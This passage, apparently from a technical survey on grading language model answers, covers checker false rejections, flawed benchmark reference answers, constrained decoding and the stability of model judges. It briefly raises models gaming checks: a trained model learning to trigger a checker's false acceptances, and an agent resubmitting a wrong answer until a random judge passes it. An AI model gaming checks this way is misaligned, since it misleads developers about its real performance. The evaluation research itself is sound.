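In training, false rejections matter most on hard questions, where a model produces few correct responses. Early in one run, Prime rejected every response to 50% of the questions, while the two language models rejected every response to only 35%. The model being trained therefore learned nothing from 15% of the questions, although it had solved each of them at least once.

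Xu and colleagues' remedy is a small model, also called TinyV, that rechecks only the answers Prime rejects. They trained it on 159,000 examples, starting from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. TinyV receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and either upholds or overturns the rejection.

This arrangement can only remove false rejections and can only add false acceptances. If the second checker has error rates *a*₂ and *r*₂ on the answers that the first one rejected, the combined rates are:

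r = r₁ · r₂
a = a₁ + (1 − a₁) · a₂

For example, suppose the first checker rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. If a second checker overturns 80% of the false rejections but accepts 3% of the wrong answers, *r* falls from 14% to 2.8%, *a* rises from 0 to 3%, and *J* improves from 0.86 to 0.94. This improvement may not hold in training, where a model could learn to trigger the new false acceptances.

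Training with TinyV raised the average score on four maths benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for its maths version. It added about 6% overhead to training. Most of the gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from questions with hard-to-check answers, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three, the average rose by only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for the maths model. Prime marked those three, so their scores may understate the improvement. Still, TinyV seems to help mainly on the kinds of question that Prime had been marking badly.

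### Wrong reference answers

Comparing answers more carefully does not help if the reference answer is wrong. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the θs are angles between stars. The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The question's author made a mistake in the last line of arithmetic, and the correct answer is 2 − √2.

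A wrong reference answer causes both kinds of error. The checker fails every correct response and passes any response that repeats the author's mistake. In training, a model learns nothing from the problem if all its responses are correct, but if one repeats the mistake, training reinforces that response.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and internal reviewers made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain, mostly because checking them needed further expertise or evidence. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the wording or the worked solution, not in the answer.

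One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A draft model proposes tokens, and the main model accepts each one with a probability equal to the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it, capped at 1. The question asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The reference answer was "less than 1", because of small numerical differences between computations on a graphics chip. But in theory the two probabilities are identical, so the answer is exactly 1.

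The revisions raised most models' scores by 8 to 10 points on the text-only questions. On questions whose wording or answer had changed, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 14.4% to 52.5%. Some of this gain may come from the method, since language models also proposed corrections. Zhai and colleagues treated these proposals only as supporting evidence, but a reviewer who sees several models agree may be inclined to side with them.

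Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 250 questions from four physics benchmarks on which the original graders had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. In 57.2% of cases, the question or the reference answer was defective. In another 38.0%, the model's answer was correct and the grader had failed to recognise it. The model was wrong in the remaining 4.8%. On PHYBench, 40 of 56 rejections were of correct answers that the grader had failed to recognise, while on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 86 of 98 were due to a defective question or reference answer. When two physicists reviewed the same case, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third had to decide.

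### When models overtake the people who wrote the answers

The same number of wrong reference answers does more damage as models improve. Suppose a share *w* of the reference answers are wrong, the checker makes no other errors, and the model never repeats an author's mistake. If the model's true accuracy is *p*, the share of its failures that are really the benchmark's fault is:

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − p))

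If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, they account for about 10% of the answers marked wrong for a model that is right half the time. That share rises to 34% for a model that is right 90% of the time, and to 84% for one that is right 99% of the time. Even a perfect model could not score above 95%. A weaker model that has learned some of the wrong reference answers, perhaps from a leak, could score higher than the perfect one.

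Errors in reference answers also become harder to find as models improve. When models were much weaker than the people who wrote the answers, it was reasonable to assume that the reference was right in a disagreement. That assumption fails once a model is at least as reliable as those people, and an expert then has to rework the problem to settle who is right.

TheoPhysEval's reference solutions contained errors, even though specialists in the field wrote them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues at first concluded that GPT-6 Astra had made errors on several problems, but when they went back to the experts, the errors turned out to be in the experts' own solutions. Once these were corrected, Astra had solved 49 of the 50 problems. No model solved the last one, which asked for a differential equation that reproduces a given curve. Its intended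 solution stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation", which Chandra and colleagues admit might seem unfair.

Disagreement with a strong model is a useful sign that a reference answer needs another look. But if a team rechecks only the questions where a model was marked wrong, its corrections can only raise that model's score. A response that repeats a mistake in the reference answer is marked correct, so nobody reviews it. For CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, Ansari and colleagues had specialists check every question, whatever the model had answered. The specialists outlined their own approach before reading the reference solution, and they found faults in 30 of the 50 questions.

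## Structured outputs and constrained decoding

Many extraction and comparison errors happen because a model can write the same answer in many ways. A developer can prevent some of these errors by requiring a structured output, a response in a fixed machine-readable form. The most common form is JSON, a text format with named fields. A checker can read the answer from `{"answer": 71}` by looking up the `answer` field, without searching through sentences. A schema defines which fields the response must have and what each may contain, such as a whole number from 0 to 999.

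### Three ways to get a fixed form

The simplest way to get structured output is to describe the format in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked three small models for JSON this way, and only 61.5% of their responses matched the schema.

A program can also validate the finished response and ask again if it does not fit the required format. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) allowed up to three retries because OpenAI's function calling, a feature for passing a model's output to other software, often returned JSON that the program could not read. Each retry requires another model call and gives the model another attempt at the question, which could raise its score.

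At each step of generation, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format, so a response can be left unfinished but can't otherwise be invalid. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that constrained decoding raised the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2%. Many of the remaining invalid responses probably reached the token limit before the closing bracket.

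Product names can hide these differences. OpenAI's "JSON mode", for example, is meant to produce valid JSON but does not enforce a particular schema, so a response could still lack the answer field.

### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running the model picks one. Constrained decoding adds the following procedure:

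1. Before generation starts, the program converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted text. For a simple schema, the grammar can be a regular expression.
2. The program turns the grammar into a finite-state machine, which keeps track of how much of the required form the model has written.
3. At each step, the machine's current state determines which tokens may come next.
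4. The program masks all other tokens by setting their probability to zero.
5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token. The machine then moves to its next state.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a format that permits only "Yes." or "No.". The first token must be "Yes" or "No", the next must be the full stop, and then the response must end. Brackets nested to any depth need a more powerful grammar, because a finite-state machine cannot count an unlimited number of open brackets, but the masking works the same way.

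Let *p*(*t*) be the model's probability for token *t*, given the prompt and the text so far, and let *Z* be the total probability of all permitted tokens. The new probability is:

q(t) = p(t) / Z if t is permitted, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model is about to write its answer as a single token. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right number, 0.1 to a wrong number and 0.3 to text that the checker cannot parse. The schema permits only numbers, so *Z* is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. After masking, the right number has a probability of 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.857 and the wrong one has 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.143.

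Over many such questions, masking raises the score from 60% to about 86%, although the model is no better at the task. Unreadable answers disappear, and readable wrong answers rise from 10% to about 14%, so right answers still outnumber wrong ones six to one. Whether 86% is a fairer score depends on what the mask removed. If most of the removed text contained the right number in an awkward form, masking recovered answers the model had already reached. If the model was about to write that it did not know, masking made it guess.

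### How rescaling at each step changes the odds

Most answers take several tokens, and the program rescales the probabilities at each of them. The probability of a complete answer becomes:

q(answer) = p(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Here Z₁ to Zₙ are the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step in generating that answer. These totals can differ between two answers, in which case masking changes the answers' relative odds.

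For example, suppose the schema permits only whole numbers and the correct answer is 14. The model's first token is "14" with probability 0.4 and "3" with probability 0.6. It always ends the number after "14", but after "3" it continues with ".5" with probability 0.9 and ends the number with probability 0.1. Without masking, the response is 14 in 40% of cases, 3 in 6% and 3.5 in 54%.

Masking has no effect on the first token, since both options are permitted. At the second token, it blocks the decimal point, so a model that has written "3" has to stop there. The response is now 14 in 40% of cases and 3 in 60%, although 14 was almost seven times as likely as 3 before masking.

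Validating and retrying would avoid this distortion. A program that discards every 3.5 and tries again ends up with 14 in 87% of cases (0.4 / 0.46). Grammar-aligned decoding approximates these odds while discarding fewer responses, because exact sampling would take too much computation.

A schema can also affect the answer without changing the odds in this way. If every valid response must start with `{"answer":`, the totals for those tokens are the same for all answers and cancel out, but the model must then continue from an opening it would rarely have chosen. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 with a schema that had only an answer field. The model answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, with probability 0.46. When it could first write a free draft, it gave the correct answer, 14, with probability close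 to 1. The error probably comes more from the lack of space for working than from masking, since any method that requires an immediate answer would have the same drawback.

### The dispute over reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format restrictions significantly reduced models' reasoning ability, and that stricter restrictions generally did more harm. The largest drop was on the Last Letter task, in which a model joins the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. Llama 3 8B got about 70% right in free text and less than 10% in JSON mode.

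The company .txt, which makes tools for constrained decoding, published a reply by Kurt titled *Say What You Mean*. Kurt found that the two conditions had used different prompts. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Tam and colleagues had also used another language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract answers from the free text. On one set of recorded responses, a strict regular expression gave a score of 35%, Claude gave 57%, and a handwritten set of looser patterns gave 61%.

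Kurt then repeated the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Constrained JSON scored slightly higher than unconstrained responses on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects, which tests whether a model can track a series of swaps. The Last Letter difference amounts to six of 150 questions and may arise because the schema requires exactly four capital letters, which blocks some wrong answers. But the results do show that the collapse to below 10% was mostly due to the prompt.

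Castillo confirmed this for Llama and then ran the same tasks on GPT-4o mini, with mixed results. On GSM8K and Last Letter, free text and constrained JSON scored within two points of each other. On Shuffled Objects, free text scored 95.1% and constrained JSON 89.8%. With three solved examples in the prompt, the gap widened, with free text at 92.7% and constrained JSON at 65.9%. JSON mode, which enforces no schema, did slightly worse at 62.6%, so masking is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

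### Separating the prompt from the mask

*The Format Tax*, a later and larger study from April 2026, tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, GPQA and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The models answered in free text and in four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). For each format, the researchers ran the same prompts with and without masking. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when masking enforced it. The request alone therefore accounted for about 4 of the 6 points lost.

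A likely reason is that models reason less when they have to answer in a set format. The formatted response was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the format had shortened or lengthened the response most.

Masking had a much larger effect in some cases than the average suggests. With JSON on MATH-500, it increased the loss by between 3.5 and 10.9 points in four of the six models. SmolLM3 3B, for example, lost 11.9 points from the request alone and 22.8 with masking added. Lee and colleagues tested four commercial models, and three of them (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost nothing on average from the request. But when masking forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as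 "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

Reddy and colleagues made the same comparison on MATH-500 with six older models and got nearly the opposite result. Describing the JSON schema in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and masking lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.4% with a plain prompt, 71.2% with the schema in the prompt and 43.6% with masking.

The two studies used different models, schemas and scoring, so it is hard to know which result generalises. Scoring could explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues first checked MATH-500 answers with an algebra library, but it missed correct answers wrapped in the various formats, which made the formats look more harmful than they were. They therefore switched to a judge.

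### How much the model and the schema matter

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, June 2026) argues that formats do harm only when a model is already close to its limits. Fan tested this on 100 of the hardest MATH problems. One prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning. Another contained a long JSON schema with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. A third asked for the same details in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of a longer prompt.

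| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's score fell mostly because 49% of its JSON responses hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its score up to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini's responses never reached the limit, and raising it barely helped, so the long schema seems to have made its reasoning worse.

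JSON itself was probably not the problem. With a short schema that had a reasoning field and an answer field, GPT-4o mini scored 58.3%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary reasoning in the same experiment. Haiku and GPT-4o did slightly better with the short schema than without it. With only an answer field, GPT-4o's score dropped from 56.3% to 17.0% because it no longer wrote out its reasoning.

Fan also questions whether strong commercial models are immune to the problem, as most of those in *The Format Tax* appeared to be. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 AIME problems with free reasoning and 91.0% in JSON. This seven-problem difference could be chance (p = 0.09). The evidence that strong models cope well is also weaker than the table suggests. Sonnet scored 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the long-schema test, down from 93% in the original run. Fan attributes the drop to a change in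 Anthropic's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed the same, but outsiders cannot check this. None of these experiments used grammar-based masking, so they cannot show whether masking causes additional harm.

### A proof that masking does no harm

In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues argue that masking itself never lowers accuracy if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their proof uses the formula for complete answers. If the model's reasoning is fixed and the correct answer has probability *p*, masking divides *p* by Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ. Each *Z* is at most 1, so the result is at least *p*.

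This is compatible with the distortion described earlier. In the example with 14 and 3, masking left the correct answer's probability at 0.4 but raised the probability of 3 tenfold. The proof shows that the correct answer does not become less likely, but retrying until a response is valid could make it much more likely.

The proof assumes that the reasoning is fixed. If the schema includes a field for reasoning, the mask also applies to that field and can change the reasoning and therefore the answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could then be positive or negative. The large losses that Reddy and colleagues measured do not contradict the proof, because their schema required the model to write its steps inside a JSON list.

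The schema must also permit the correct answer. If the answer is 14/3 and the field accepts only whole numbers, masking gives that answer zero probability. Formatting can cause the same problem less obviously. Many models put Markdown code fences before and after JSON, and a mask that requires the response to begin with a bracket blocks them. If the checker would have accepted a fenced response, the mask has excluded an answer that counts as correct, and the proof no longer applies.

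Blocking the usual wording can lower accuracy even when an acceptable alternative exists. In one experiment, models had to label film reviews as positive or negative, but the mask permitted only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models under matched prompts. On GSM8K and Last Letter, masking never lowered a model's average score and sometimes raised it greatly. When Qwen3.5 9B wrote both its reasoning and its answer in JSON, masking raised its Last Letter score from 23.1% to 86.7%.

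Much of that gain probably comes from strict parsing. The researchers counted any response outside the exact format as wrong, including JSON inside a code fence. On GSM8K, their parser could read only 0.2% of Gemma 2 9B's unmasked JSON responses, so the model scored 0%, compared with 86.7% with masking. In *The Format Tax*, the checker tried other extraction rules when the JSON did not parse, so unmasked models still got credit for many badly formatted answers. Masking will look much better under strict parsing, even if it doesn't affect how well a model reasons.

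Some of the gains came from what Nguyen and colleagues call validity constraints, which limit the answer as well as the format. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% on Last Letter when it reasoned in free text and put only its final answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON format did not improve the score, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one case, the model's reasoning correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y, but its final answer was "aaday", which the constraint changed to "aady".

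A benchmark designer may not want this kind of help, since the model's own final answer was wrong. A tighter schema can also lower the score. When Reddy and colleagues changed the answer field for GSM8K from text to a whole number, Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 45.9%. In their schema, the mask also constrained the model's reasoning.

### Reasoning before formatting

The studies disagree about what causes the loss, but most recommend letting the model finish reasoning before it has to produce the required format.

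The easiest fix is to put a reasoning field before the answer field. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. This order worked well in Fan's test of the short schema, but some models reason badly inside JSON. In the October experiments, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% on Last Letter with a reasoning field and 71.0% when it reasoned outside the JSON, under the same four-letter rule. Qwen3 8B did slightly better with the field, at 79.6% against 76.4%. Developers therefore have to test this arrangement on each model.

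The model can also reason in free text and switch to the required form at the end. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, masking starts only after the model produces a trigger token, such as the one that would normally end its response. This adds about 10 to 20 tokens but removes the need for a second, larger model to extract the answer. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% this way, compared with 74.7% when Claude 3 Haiku extracted its answers. On Last Letter, the two methods were about equal.

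Another version uses two separate calls, which roughly doubles the number of tokens. The first prompt does not mention a format, and the second asks the model to convert its finished answer. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with the single-call method and significantly reduced it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted response gave a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but significantly reduced accuracy in 11 of the 72 comparisons.

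Reddy and colleagues call their version draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the structured response in a second pass, with the draft in its context and the mask on. The draft leads the model to give more probability to tokens that the schema permits, so the mask alters its probabilities less. The method raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on GSM8K to 39.0%, from 15.2% with ordinary constrained decoding.

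The second pass also loses many answers that the draft had right. On MATH-500, 76.0% of Qwen2.5 14B's drafts were correct, but only 58.6% of its structured responses were. With ordinary constrained decoding, 47.6% were correct. In the four smaller models for which Reddy and colleagues report these changes, the second pass made between 16% and 27% of correct drafts wrong and corrected at most 3.3% of wrong ones. If the only purpose is to score a benchmark, extracting the answer from the draft with a good parser could be better than asking for JSON.

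Part of the method's advantage comes from the extra text. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of tokens, the gain for Qwen2.5 1.5B shrank from 23 points to 3.4, though the 600-token limit was tight for a method that needs to write everything twice. The method was slightly slower in their tests, with the 7B model taking 1.78 minutes to answer all 500 problems, compared with 1.57 minutes for ordinary constrained decoding.

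They also tested whether it is enough to apply the mask only after the reasoning. A small reasoning model scored 63.2% with an unstructured answer, 51.2% when the mask applied only to the answer, and 62.6% with the draft-conditioned method. This suggests that masking only the answer can still lower scores. But a second model wrote the structured response in the draft-conditioned version, so the mask was not the only difference.

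All of these methods can supply an answer that the reasoning never reached, because the schema requires something in the answer field. Language models that extract answers from free text can do the same. A schema can reduce this risk by permitting a value such as "no answer", but only if the model outputs that value.

### Valid responses with wrong answers

Constrained decoding guarantees that a finished response has the required form. The values in its fields can still be wrong, and a wrong value may be harder to notice than a parsing failure.

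Ray measured this on models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They answered simple questions on topics such as arithmetic, logic and swapped objects, using a schema that had only an answer field. When the prompt asked for JSON, 19.7% of the answers were right, but some were in malformed JSON, so only 12.0% of the responses were both correct and usable. With masking, every response fitted the schema and 11.0% were correct. Masking thus hardly changed the share of correct and usable responses, but it raised the share that were valid and wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%, so nearly all the failures would pass a format check.

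Masking made SmolLM2 1.7B more accurate, because the model had often failed to produce usable JSON without it. The two Qwen models became less accurate, and in a separate test masking lowered a 3B Qwen model's accuracy from 39.0% to 23.7%. Without a reasoning field, these models had little room to work out an answer. In a smaller experiment with four models, average accuracy was 26.8% with the answer field alone, 36.5% with a field for a short explanation, and 40.7% when the models solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards.

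The clearest example is a calendar task in which Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into JSON with a date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. Every response fitted the schema with or without masking, but the share with all the details right fell from 91.5% without masking to 48.0% with it. Of the 104 masked responses that failed, 102 had only the duration wrong. For example, one request was for a 30-minute meeting, and the model produced a valid calendar entry for 180 minutes.

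This result is puzzling, because a mask should have little to block if the model already writes valid JSON. The masking software may have been stricter than the validator. For example, it may have required a particular field order or spacing, which JSON validators normally ignore. A software bug could also produce such a regular error. Ray did not identify the cause, but found that SmolLM2's accuracy on the simple questions differed between two constrained decoding programs, one of which needed a patch before it would run. The drop of 43.5 points is therefore weak evidence about masking in general.

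This case is good evidence that a format check can miss a serious failure. The schema required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1, which both 30 and 180 satisfy. Retry logic would not have helped either, because it runs only when validation fails. To catch the error, a checker has to compare the duration in the response with the one in the request.

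## Language models as checkers and the need for stable verdicts

A short program can compare two meeting durations if the request has a fixed form. If the request is an ordinary sentence, the checker has to interpret it, so developers usually use a language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the response and often a reference answer. It may write out some reasoning before its verdict, and a program then has to extract that verdict as it would any other answer.

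A language model judge can recognise that "it doubles" and "a twofold increase" mean the same thing, which no algebra library can do. But it can misread a response, and it may return a different verdict if run again on the same response.

### Judges compared with rules

For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response. At least two people labelled every response. The checkers had to tell the correct responses from the wrong ones using a reference answer. The table shows the share of verdicts that four of the checkers got right.

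| Checker | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 83.6% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 8.6% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83.2% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% | 89.8% | 95.8% | 90.0% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% | 95.8% |

Math-Verify's average makes it look worse than it is. Half of the responses are wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would score 50%, and false rejections alone cannot explain a score of 8.6%. The evaluation probably counted each parsing failure as an error, whether or not the response was correct. Math-Verify is also a maths library, and on numerical answers it did as well as the smallest judge in the table, though the best judge scored 14 points higher.

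Very small judges are too inaccurate to replace rules. Llama 3.2 1B was right only 44% of the time. Larger judges are more accurate, but Yan and colleagues point out that running one during training can take about as much computing power as generating the responses.

They also built a harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, from 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best judge, GPT-4o, was right on 72.6% of them. But 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. Yan and colleagues attribute the surplus of wrong responses to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. Since the set contains only disputed cases, its scores are weak evidence of how often judges fail on ordinary responses.

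According to Gupta and Joshi, the same project also used judges to provide rewards in training. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

Another team also named its benchmark VerifyBench, so a "VerifyBench score" means little unless the paper says which benchmark it used. This second benchmark covers several scientific subjects and compares general-purpose models with models trained specifically for checking. Gupta and Joshi report that the specialised checkers were more accurate but missed valid variants of the reference answer.

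Accuracy also doesn't show whether a checker's errors are false rejections or false acceptances. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both on MATH-500 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi report that, in those measurements, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a judge had 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances. If the false rejections are a share of correct answers and the false acceptances a share of wrong answers, *J* is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge.

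The judge can still produce a score closer to the truth than the rules do, because its two kinds of error partly cancel. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 73.8% with the judge and 71.7% with the rules. But the judge would shrink a true 50-point gap between two models to 25 points, while the rules would shrink it only to 45.

Other judges may have quite different error rates. MATH-500 is well suited to rule-based checking because most of its answers are numbers or formulas. Not every model used as a checker is too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, which passed only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

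Newer judges make far fewer mistakes. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs with labels for objective correctness. GPT-4o, from 2024, agreed with the labels 66.7% of the time, compared with 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026. But a judge that does well on one benchmark can do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench.

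### Judging without a reference answer

Judging is harder without a reference answer, because the judge has to work out whether the response is correct instead of only deciding whether two answers match. When Yan and colleagues withheld the reference answers, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 74.0%.

The loss depends on which model wrote the responses. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in maths, general knowledge and logic, then had each model judge responses from all 15 without a reference answer. On maths, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong responses from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3 32B. Even if Qwen2.5 72B accepted every correct response from Qwen3 32B, its *J* on that model's responses would be only 0.17.

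Stronger models' errors might be harder to spot only because those models fail on harder problems. To reduce this effect, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. They argue that stronger models' errors are harder to spot because a strong model may overlook one case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer, whereas weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. When they had another language model look for surface errors, it found fewer in stronger models' responses.

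Judges also reject more correct responses when problems are hard. Gupta and Joshi report that false rejections rose from 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% on the hardest. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the response, so they rejected a correct response if their own answer was wrong.

A better judge does not always solve this. Zhou and colleagues also used judges to filter responses, keeping only those the judge accepted. On moderately easy maths problems, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma 2 9B and the 27B version from 10.3 points to 2.5. But when the responses came from strong models, filtering with GPT-4o improved the results only slightly more than filtering with Qwen2.5 7B. Today's best judges would catch more of these errors, but they also have to check stronger models.

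### The case for a deterministic checker

A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same question, and a check is supposed to show which responses to keep. One argument is that a checker must therefore be more deterministic than the task it checks. If the checker also varies, a developer cannot tell whether a changed verdict came from the response or from the checker.

Retries make this worse. Suppose a judge passes a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, independently on each run, and an agent keeps resubmitting that answer. The probability that it passes at least once in *n* attempts is:

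1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a checker has an independent 5% chance of passing a wrong answer each time it is submitted, the answer has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A deterministic checker gives the same answer the same verdict every time. If it wrongly passes 5% of wrong answers, those pass on the first attempt, and resubmitting the other 95% does not change the verdict.

False rejections accumulate too. Suppose a judge checks each step of a 20-step task and wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps. Flawless work then passes all 20 checks with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the judge rejects a third of it.

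This second example supports low error rates more than determinism. A deterministic checker that fails on 2% of good steps would also stop about a third of good work if the 20 steps are different and its errors are unrelated, and retrying a rejected step would not change the verdict. With the random judge, one retry for each rejected step cuts the share of good work it stops to 0.8%, but a wrong answer that had a 5% chance of passing now has a chance of nearly 10%. Determinism does help when the same work goes through the same check 20 times, for example because a team repeats all its tests after every change. A deterministic checker then stops 2% of good work in total, while the random judge stops about a third.

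A developer can make any judge deterministic by storing each verdict and reusing it for identical responses, but an agent that changes one word would still get a new verdict. A useful checker must also ignore changes that don't affect the answer. Deterministic rules can also fail at this. Math-Verify, for example, accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

### How often verdicts change

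Setting a judge's temperature to zero is the usual way to make its verdicts repeatable, but in practice the same input often still produces different verdicts. Temperature controls the randomness of the model's output. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same verdict.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four judges at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. The judges compared responses from ten models with a fixed baseline response and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each judge saw every pair ten times, with the text and order unchanged. The flip rate is the probability that two of these ten runs give different verdicts, averaged over all comparisons in a benchmark.

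| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The flips were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the comparisons. For the rest, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, and the other judges had similar rates on the comparisons where their verdicts varied. Ayyagari treats these as close calls, but identified them by the flips, without separately measuring how similar the responses were. This rate also depends on the number of runs. With ten runs, a single dissenting verdict gives a flip rate of 20%, and an even split gives 56%.

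The true flip rates may be higher, because Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud platform from returning stored results, which would hide some flips. If the platform returned stored results more often for Haiku, that could explain part of Haiku's apparent stability as a judge.

In a pilot experiment, about 24% of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable. Gemini sometimes wrote very long explanations, probably because it was repeating itself, and reached the 4,096-token limit before giving a verdict. Ayyagari had set Gemini's reasoning budget to the minimum, so the figure is not typical of the model. Requiring a structured output with an explanation followed by a verdict nearly eliminated the problem. In the main experiment, at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were valid.

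Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports a higher average flip rate of 13.6% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared two responses 50 times. However, the runs used the default temperature of 1, and Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so some flips may reflect a preference for one position. The responses were also deliberately close in quality. At temperature zero, the judges flipped less often but were still not fully consistent.

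The two studies also define the flip rate differently. Yagubyan counts the share of verdicts that differ from the majority. If a judge prefers one response in 90% of runs, the flip rate by this count is 10%, although two randomly chosen runs would disagree 18% of the time. By Yagubyan's measure, the median question had a flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but about a quarter of the questions exceeded 20%.

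Both studies tested judgments of which of two responses was better, which is often a matter of taste. Verdicts on whether an answer matches a reference are probably more stable, but neither study measured this.

### Suspected causes

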